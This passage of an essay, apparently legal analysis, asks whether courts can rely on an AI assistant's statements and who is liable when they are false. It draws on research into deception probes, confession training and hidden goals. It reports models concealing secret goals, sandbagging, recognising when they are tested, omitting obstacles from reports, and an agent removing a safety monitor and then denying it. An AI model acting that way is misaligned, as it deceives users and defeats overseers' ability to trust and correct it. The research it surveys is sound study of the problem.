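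Even a perfect score would not guarantee that a model is honest. The test defines belief as what a model consistently says when it is not under pressure, so a strategically deluded model would count as honest. It also checks only for explicit falsehoods, so an assistant could pass even if it misled a jury by saying "red" without mentioning that half the camera frames were missing.

### Training a model to confess

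Another approach is to accept that a model may mislead and train it to admit this when asked. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations. In each, the model answered a school-level question, wrongly in half the cases, and then said truthfully whether its answer had been right. The researchers next gave the model long tasks with a goal it had to keep secret. In one, the goal was to book a group's travel using only American Airlines, even though other flights were far cheaper.

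The untrained model never admitted to a secret goal. When the trained model had one, it almost always admitted it, and when it had none, it falsely admitted to one in at most 1 percent of cases. Training to admit small factual errors had carried over to a different kind of concealment. This result is encouraging for the collision case, because an instruction to favor the car's owner resembles the instruction to favor an airline.

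The training did not stop the model from pursuing the secret goal, though. The model confessed what it had been told to do, whether or not it had succeeded. In these experiments the goal was written in the model's instructions, which a court could order the maker to produce. Confession would be more valuable for a bias nobody wrote down, such as one a model picked up in training.

In December 2025 OpenAI published work on training models to confess. After its main answer, the model writes a report on whether it followed its instructions, and training rewards that report only for honesty. The model is not penalized for admitting a fault, a little like a witness who has been given immunity, but this doesn't guarantee that the report is true.

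AI models sometimes report behaviors they don't have. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) tested methods for making a model describe behaviors that researchers had secretly trained into it. The paper's own method detected all seven behaviors. With an earlier method, models consistently reported wrong behaviors in place of some of the real ones, so asking again would not have exposed the mistake. The new method roughly halved the rate of these false reports but did not eliminate them.

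### Lie detectors

A lie detector for AI need not rely on the model's statements about itself. The usual kind is a probe, a classifier trained to distinguish honest from dishonest replies by the model's internal activity. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains that detection is easiest if some internal pattern reliably occurs whenever a model lies. At the other extreme, a model that only looked up stored answers would process true and false ones identically, so a probe could not tell them apart.

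The best recent results suggest that many current models are closer to the easy case. *Telling FIBS* (2026) tested probes on eight models that researchers had given hidden goals. On five of them, the probes separated false denials of the goal from true ones with AUCs between 90.4 and 99.7 percent. The probes had been trained on a different type of falsehood, so they generalized fairly well. But on a model that deliberately underperformed at mathematics, the AUC was 63 percent, not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing.

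Other studies have found larger failures on unfamiliar cases. *Did you lie?* (2026) tested four detectors on 13 models that researchers had trained to lie, after confirming from the models' written reasoning that they didn't believe what they said. Detectors that worked when a prompt told a model to lie performed poorly on these models. The study also found evidence that some models in earlier experiments may not have been lying at all, which makes detectors' scores on those models hard to interpret. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) examines probes that fail when a model plays a character who denies facts the model normally states.

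Strategic delusion, in which a model produces sincere-looking rationalizations for what it does, may be the worst case for guaranteeing honesty. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) compared such a model with one that concealed its aims. Two probes caught the concealing model 96 and 100 percent of the time, but they caught the rationalizing model at most 33 percent of the time, because its internal activity lacked the conflict that the probes had learned to recognize.

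A lie detector would not catch honest mistakes, so detecting those requires a different tool. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) found that probes for factual errors performed almost no better than chance outside the data they were trained on.

The face-recognition example shows how much a probe's accuracy matters. Suppose again that there is a one-in-ten chance that the system has a hidden goal of finding matches. An expert asks it about such a goal, it denies having one, and a probe classifies the denial as honest. If the probe catches 95 percent of false denials and wrongly flags 5 percent of true ones, the chance of a hidden goal falls to about 0.6 percent. A "match" then multiplies the odds by about 42, nearly as much as one from a source known to have no motive. If the probe catches only 33 percent of false denials, the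 chance of a hidden goal is still about 7 percent and the multiplier is about 17, hardly better than the 14 the court had without the probe.

So a passing result is strong evidence of honesty if the probe can detect the kind of dishonesty at issue, and very weak evidence otherwise. The expert would need to test the probe on several kinds of lie it was not trained on, as *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) does in a case study. In one kind, a model changes its answer under pressure, and in another, it claims the opposite of its established description of itself. Neither closely resembles an assistant shading a report about a crash, so a court would want a further test built around that situation.

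### What developers promise

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published documents that describe how their models should behave. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, says that Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive the people it deals with, even with a white lie, although honesty is not one of the document's few absolute rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's reliance on rules of action.

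In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized its rules, the Model Spec, around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that this means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. That is the right list for the collision case because it covers the color of the light, whether the assistant looked at the footage, and how sure it was.

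But some of the rules are defaults. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, Mowshowitz's review of the February 2025 version, lists "Do not lie" as a user-level rule. The October version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), lets users and developers explicitly override defaults at this level, and Mowshowitz reports that users still can. This flexibility is useful because people ask chatbots to write fiction and play characters. But if "Do not lie" is still a user-level rule, an instruction from the car company might override it, whereas a lawyer who calls a witness cannot release her from the oath.

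OpenAI also admits that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) notes that a week before the October update, the company disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that in two tests its new GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Such an omission would not count as a lie on the MASK benchmark, but when an agent reports that it finished a job, an opponent needs to know about exactly these obstacles.

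These documents have some value as evidence. They give an opponent a standard to compare a model's behavior with, and a maker that publishes its shortfalls makes that comparison easier. But they describe only what the companies are aiming for. If the bystander's employer had a handbook requiring honesty, no judge would accept it in place of her oath.

### What a court could rely on

None of this yet guarantees honesty. Honesty training can make lies rarer, and a lie detector can sometimes catch them, but neither has a known error rate for a statement like the assistant's reply. An oath doesn't guarantee honesty either, since some witnesses lie under it. A court could reasonably accept an AI system's statement without being certain it was honest, if the party offering it could show how likely it was to be a lie.

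A court would need published error rates for the type of statement at issue, such as how often the assistant says "red" when the light facing a car is green, in similar weather and with a similar view. A general honesty score or the assistant's accuracy on exam questions would not be enough. The number of tests matters too. A system with a 2 percent rate of false "reds" would get through 150 green lights without a mistake only about 5 percent of the time, so a clean record on 150, unlike one on 20, is reasonable evidence that the rate is below 2 percent.

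The testers should measure the rate of false "reds" with both neutral and accusing questions, and with and without a hidden instruction to protect the car company's customers. If the accusation or the instruction raises the rate from 2 percent to 50 percent, the court has found the problem that the oath is supposed to prevent. If the rate stays at 2 percent, the court has some evidence that the assistant's answer does not depend on who benefits.

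Someone other than the maker should run these tests, because the maker could choose easy ones or leave out bad results. Even independent tests can mislead if a model behaves well only when it notices that it is being tested. Transformer, a publication about AI, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra often recognized when it was being tested. Apollo Research concluded that low rates of misbehavior in its tests of the model were therefore not substantial evidence about the model's alignment, meaning roughly whether its aims match what its developers intend. Testers could make tests harder to recognize by using footage and questions recorded from ordinary drives, at junctions where the signal's log shows the right answer.

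The proponent would also have to prove that the tested system is the one that produced the statement. A transcript does not prove this. OpenAI's 2025 Spec explains that developers can send the company's models a conversation containing "assistant" messages that no model wrote. OpenAI may add messages that the developer never sees, and ChatGPT may drop the earlier parts of a long conversation without the user knowing. Testing the same model with different hidden messages could therefore produce an error rate that does not apply to the statement.

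When the assistant replies, its maker could compute a digital fingerprint of the model's files, a short code that changes if any part of them changes, and store it with the saved conversation under a digital signature. Before relying on a published error rate, a tester could then check that this fingerprint matched that of the model the rate was measured on. The signature would reveal any later tampering with the record, but it would not show that the record was complete when the maker signed it. For that, the court would need an engineer from the company to testify under oath.

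## Who answers when an AI statement is false

An engineer who lies to the court about the assistant's records risks prison, but nobody faces a comparable risk for the assistant's reply. If the light was green and the grey car's driver loses the lawsuit because jurors believed the reply, he will want to know who has to compensate him.

### What stands behind a witness's word

A witness in a US federal court who knowingly lies about something that matters to the case can go to prison for up to five years. If she refuses to answer, the judge can fine or jail her for contempt. American courts protect witnesses from lawsuits over what they say on the stand, so the grey car's driver could sue the bystander for defamation over a false social media post but not over false testimony. False testimony could also damage her reputation.

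None of this affects the AI system, which has no liberty or money to lose. That could partly change under a plan Delaware officials unveiled in July 2026 for a legal entity called the AIC, which would give corporate personhood to firms that run autonomously, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). Such a firm could presumably own money and lose it in a lawsuit, though its founders might keep its account nearly empty. A judgment against the firm also wouldn't settle whether the loss mattered to the AI running it, which is the central question in the philosophical argument about answerability.

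People who present an AI system's statement in court can commit perjury only through what they themselves swear to. If the blue car's driver swears that his assistant told him the light was red, and it did, he is telling the truth even if the light was green. He would commit perjury if he invented the reply, or if he cut out the assistant's doubts and swore that the transcript was complete. An analyst who adopts the reply as her own opinion would commit perjury if she didn't believe it, but not if she was honestly mistaken. A jury can therefore hear a false AI statement even if no one in court has lied.

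The main remedy for an AI assistant's false statement is a lawsuit. A judge can hold the assistant's maker in contempt for disobeying an order to hand over records, but that punishes the maker for concealment, not for the false statement.

### Businesses that put a chatbot in front of customers

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia heard a dispute over a false statement by the airline's chatbot. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travelers, and it told him that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The chatbot's answer linked to another page of the website, which ruled out applications after travel. The airline refused the refund and argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions" (quoted in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads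 You, Who Is to Blame?*, 2026).

The tribunal found the airline negligent and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. It saw no reason why a customer should trust one part of the website more than another. Moffatt also had to show that he had relied on the chatbot. Bahr, a German lawyer, quotes the tribunal's observation that Moffatt had looked into bereavement fares and then pursued the partial refund the chatbot had described.

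Bahr expected German law to lead to a similar result, and in May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm reached one. The defendant was a cosmetic clinic whose managing directors appear in public as "Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick". Its chatbot falsely told a website visitor that both were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. When asked again, it gave them two specialist titles that do not exist. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) treats this decision and the earlier one as early signs of a pattern.

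The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued a clinic whose chatbot had called the clinic's directors specialists. The clinic replied that the chatbot worked autonomously, that no human had decided to give those answers, and that nobody could tell whether the question, the training data or missing safeguards had caused them. A contractor had built the chatbot using only the clinic's own texts, which never called the directors specialists.

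The judges were not persuaded, because the clinic had chosen to use the chatbot and had enough control over it. After the association's warning letter, the clinic arranged for a new instruction and a filter on the German word for a medical specialist, and the false answers stopped. This doesn't show that the clinic could have foreseen the error, but it shows that the clinic could prevent it once it knew, which is enough for an order about the future. For each culpable breach of the order, the clinic can be fined up to €250,000 or its directors detained for up to six months. As of June 2026 the judgment was not final, and the court had allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

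### Companies whose models describe other people

The clinic's chatbot made false claims about the clinic, but a general-purpose model can make false claims about anyone, including people who have never used it. The Taiwanese survey *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦？* (報新聞, 2026) describes several disputes over such claims.

*Walters v. OpenAI* arose after a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarize a legal complaint. ChatGPT replied that the complaint accused Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, of embezzling from a gun-rights group as its treasurer. Walters had never been its treasurer, and the complaint contained no such accusation. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. It found that the journalist had not believed the answer and that a reasonable reader in his position would not have taken it as fact. It also found that Walters had failed to prove negligence or any harm. We found no report of an appeal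 as of mid-November 2026.

In the collision case, the assistant's maker could not rely on the journalist's disbelief, because the blue car's driver believed the reply and went to court with it. But the grey car's driver would still have to show that the maker had been careless.

Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, may be better placed than Walters to show harm. It alleges that Google's AI summary contained a false claim that the state's attorney general was suing the company, and it put its losses for 2024 at $24.7 million. Google tried to move the case to federal court but missed the deadline, and a federal judge sent it back to state court in January 2026. We found no later ruling on whether the summary was defamatory.

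The activist Robby Starbuck has got further with a suit against Google. He complains of 22 outputs from August to October 2025, including invented criminal convictions and accusations of rape. In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Adams (2026) refused in July to dismiss the case. Both sides accepted for the moment that Starbuck is a public figure, so he must eventually prove "actual malice", meaning that the people at Google responsible for the output knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were.

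That would be nearly impossible if nobody at the company had heard of a statement before the model generated it. But Starbuck had sent Google's legal department two notices before any of the 22 outputs appeared. The contents of the notices are not yet in the record, but Adams thought they might show that the responsible people knew of the problem and did nothing. Under this approach, a warning matters more than the model's general tendency to make things up, which Walters had relied on in his unsuccessful case.

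German courts have been more willing to hold the company responsible. In May 2026 a regional court in Munich considered AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its search results (LG München I, 2026). Google's autocomplete had suggested adding the German word for "scam" to a search for a publishing house, and the resulting summary said that the publisher was known for dubious practices. The summary had mixed in allegations about unrelated companies, although none of the linked pages connected those companies with the publisher.

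The court treated the summary as Google's own statement because Google's AI had composed it in its own words and only Google could influence the algorithms. The judges added that the publisher might have no effective remedy if Google did not have to answer for the summary, since the linked websites had never made the claim. This last argument seems the strongest, and it applies equally to the assistant's reply if no person ever said that the light was red.

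Google contested the Munich ruling (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*). Other German courts have ruled similarly (Vetrugno, 2026, *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*). In a Hamburg case, the chatbot Grok had generated a false statement that an association received government money, and the court held its operator liable (OECD, 2026, *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims*).

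The contrast with Georgia probably stems as much from the remedies the plaintiffs sought as from different ideas about AI. Walters sought damages, for which he had to prove fault. The Munich publisher wanted an order to stop, which German courts can grant without fault. Such an order protects against repetition, but it would not give the grey car's driver his money back.

### When the chatbot testifies against its maker

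Some of Starbuck's evidence comes from the chatbot. He alleges that Google's AI admitted giving false information about him to 2,843,917 users and admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Google objected that he was asking the court to believe an AI he called a habitual source of falsehoods.

Adams let both allegations stand, because a Delaware plaintiff at this stage needs only to show that a claim is possible. They should count for much less at trial. The experiments on self-reports give little reason to trust a model's account of its own design. A chatbot can also produce a precise number of users without having seen any usage records, so Google's logs would be much better evidence.

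A court in Aachen showed similar trust in a model in September 2026. Google's AI Mode had attributed another professor's criminal conviction to a doctor, and Google twice declined to act on his complaints. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) reports that the court found Google could easily have checked by giving the doctor's objections to its own AI, which would have concluded that the statements were false. The AI might have reached that conclusion, but models also abandon correct answers when someone objects. Comparing the answer with its sources, as the Munich court suggested, is a more reliable check.

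### Speech or product

American developers could also argue that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output as speech. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son killed himself in 2024 after long conversations with chatbots that played fictional characters. She sued Character Technologies, which ran the chatbots, and Google. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the companies argued that users have a right to receive the chatbots' words. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to hold, at that stage, that the output was speech. She let most of the claims continue, including product liability claims based on the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court decided the question.

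If courts accepted that a chatbot's output is speech, its developers could still be liable for defamation, because false statements of fact can be defamatory even when they are speech. But the ruling might protect developers from claims that the chatbot was a badly designed product. Bhardwaj (2026) argues in *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots* that US courts should hold these companies responsible.

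The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. Manufacturers must pay for harm from defective products without proof of negligence, and they cannot exclude that liability by contract. A claimant who makes a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that a defect is likely. The subpostmasters, by contrast, had to overcome a presumption that the computer was working properly.

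The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and loss of personal data files, but not damage to a reputation or purely financial loss. It would therefore not cover Moffatt's fare, the damage to Walters's reputation or the lawsuit lost by the driver of the grey car. It might help the driver of the blue car if he had been hurt because his assistant told him the junction was clear.

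Even then, the company could argue that the assistant had only supplied information, which the directive's preamble says is not a product. In a 2021 case under the older directive, an Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. The EU's Court of Justice held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. That case is closer to a chatbot giving medical advice than to an assistant misreading a camera image, where the software malfunctions before any words appear. In California, a Florida pastor is suing OpenAI over chatbot advice that he alleges led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. A European court hearing a similar claim would have to decide whether the words or the software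 was defective.

### Four ways to assign responsibility

**The developer as declarant.** The law could treat a model's statements as its developer's own. The developer would then pay when a false statement harmed someone, which makes sense because its engineers can do the most to reduce the error rate. The rule would deter companies from releasing poorly tested models, but it would also encourage them to make their models say less. A developer that pays for false statements about named people, and earns nothing extra from true ones, might have its model refuse to discuss a surgeon's real record of malpractice. In court, Roth's objection to treating the programmer as the speaker would also apply.

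One approach treats the deployer as speaking through an agent, so the business that deploys the system pays, as Air Canada did. *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* supports this approach by comparing a chatbot with human writers whose employer must answer for their mistakes. The rule discourages businesses from using chatbots for jobs they do badly, but only if customers sue. Suppose, with invented figures, that a chatbot gives 10,000 wrong answers a year and each costs a customer $650. If one customer in a thousand sues and wins, the business pays $6,500 for $6.5 million in losses, and it has no financial reason to spend $100,000 on a fix. Suits by consumer associations, like the one in Hamm, can give the business more reason to fix the chatbot.

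Treating chatbots as agents would also change what juries hear. If the hearsay rule on employees and agents covered chatbots, a customer like Moffatt could offer a screenshot of the chatbot's promise as evidence against the airline. Under the same rule, a chatbot's invented confession could count as an admission by Google. In the collision case, the car company might be the deployer. But if the blue car's driver had asked a general chatbot on his phone, he might be the only deployer, because no business would have deployed it for accidents.

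The costs would fall heavily on small businesses, which cannot inspect the models they buy. An airline may be able to make its supplier share the risk by contract, but a two-doctor clinic probably can't.

Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 30(b)(6) lets a party to a lawsuit question a company before trial through witnesses the company designates. The party lists the topics, and the company must choose one or more people to speak for it and prepare them with the information reasonably available to it. A party can also use the rule to question a company outside the lawsuit by serving a subpoena. The grey car's driver could already use it to question the assistant's maker. A new rule could require the maker to send such a witness to trial whenever a party offered the assistant's reply as evidence that what it said was true.

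This arrangement differs from Coleman's proximate witness mainly because the company has a duty to find the answers, so sending an engineer who knows nothing about the listed topics is not enough. Nobody pays for the error, but the company must spend staff time, and a witness who lies commits perjury. The arrangement would deter careless record-keeping and, to a lesser degree, careless testing. It is also the only one of the four designed to produce information before the verdict. The others provide payment only after someone has shown that the statement was false, which the grey car's driver may be unable to do without that information.

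A developer could offer a warranty or insurance for a defined use. It could promise, for example, that a particular version reads traffic signals correctly under stated conditions, and pay a fixed sum whenever it doesn't. Suppose the sum is $50,000 and the assistant makes 10,000 crash reports a year, in half of which the light was green. If it wrongly reports red for 2 percent of green lights, it makes 100 such errors a year, and the warranty costs $5 million, or $500 a report. At an error rate of 0.2 percent, it costs $50 a report. A court could therefore learn something about how accurate the developer thinks its system is from the price, or from a refusal to offer the warranty at any price.

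Users would bear most of the cost through higher prices. The developer would also need protection against users who asked leading questions until they got a false "red", so the warranty would have to specify neutral questions. Insurance could spread the risk, but Claims Journal reported that insurers are increasingly interested in excluding AI risks from their policies. In 2025, however, insurers at Lloyd's of London began backing a policy, developed by the start-up Armilla, that pays when an AI tool performs worse than expected.

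A warranty suits the collision case, where the loss is money. In a criminal trial, the witness matters more than a warranty, because no fixed sum makes up for years in prison and the developer might treat payouts for an occasional wrongful conviction as an ordinary business expense.

### What developers object to

Many useful tests of an AI model do not require access to its weights or training methods, which developers can fairly say are very valuable to competitors. The Munich court thought Google could check its summary against the linked pages, and an expert can run the assistant on altered footage without seeing its weights. If a dispute depends on the model's internals, a federal judge can issue a protective order that limits access to named experts and forbids any use outside the case. The New Jersey court in *Pickett* was willing to give the defense access to TrueAllele's source code.

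A protective order comes only after a dispute has begun. Research licenses could let universities and independent laboratories test a system earlier, so that a court would not depend on experts hired by one side. The license would have to let researchers choose their own tests and publish bad results. Otherwise, the developer could license only researchers who were likely to judge the system leniently.

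Developers also object that they can't foresee every use. This is persuasive for a general chatbot that someone consults about a crash in another country, but much less so for a company that installs an assistant in a car, since drivers will obviously ask it about accidents. The clinic in Hamm lost despite arguing that a careful business would have had no reason to prepare its chatbot for questions about the directors' titles. A warranty could deal with the harder cases by stating which uses the developer stands behind. Anyone who relied on the system for something else would then have to show independently that it was reliable.

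Disclaimers have had mixed success as a defense. OpenAI's warnings to users helped it in *Walters*, where the plaintiff did not answer its expert's evidence about them. Adams would not consider Google's warnings yet, because the record did not show which users had seen them or how prominent they were. In Munich, Google argued that people know they must check AI output. The court replied that readers' ability to check a statement does not usually excuse its author, and that the summaries would lose much of their usefulness if readers had to check every link.

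A disclaimer is a weak answer to the grey car's driver, whatever its effect between a company and its users, because he never used the assistant or agreed to anything. It could even help him. If it tells users not to rely on the assistant for important facts, his lawyer can cite it to the judge as a reason to exclude the reply.

The most practical objection is the burden of appearing in court. Suppose a maker faces 5,000 cases a year, and each takes an employee three days of preparation and testimony. That would take 15,000 working days, or about 68 full-time employees. But most of the questions would be the same in every case, so the maker could record one thorough deposition for each version of the model, with experienced opposing lawyers asking the questions, and supply the preserved logs for each case in writing. If that satisfied the parties in 19 cases out of 20, three or four employees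 could handle the rest. The party offering the AI statement could pay for their time, which would also discourage people from offering chatbot answers when they have better evidence.

Calling a company to testify about a model's answer works only if a company ran the model. When someone runs an open-weight model on a home computer, the developer has no log of the conversation and may not know it took place. The only person who could testify about how the model produced its answer might be the litigant who wants the jury to believe the answer.
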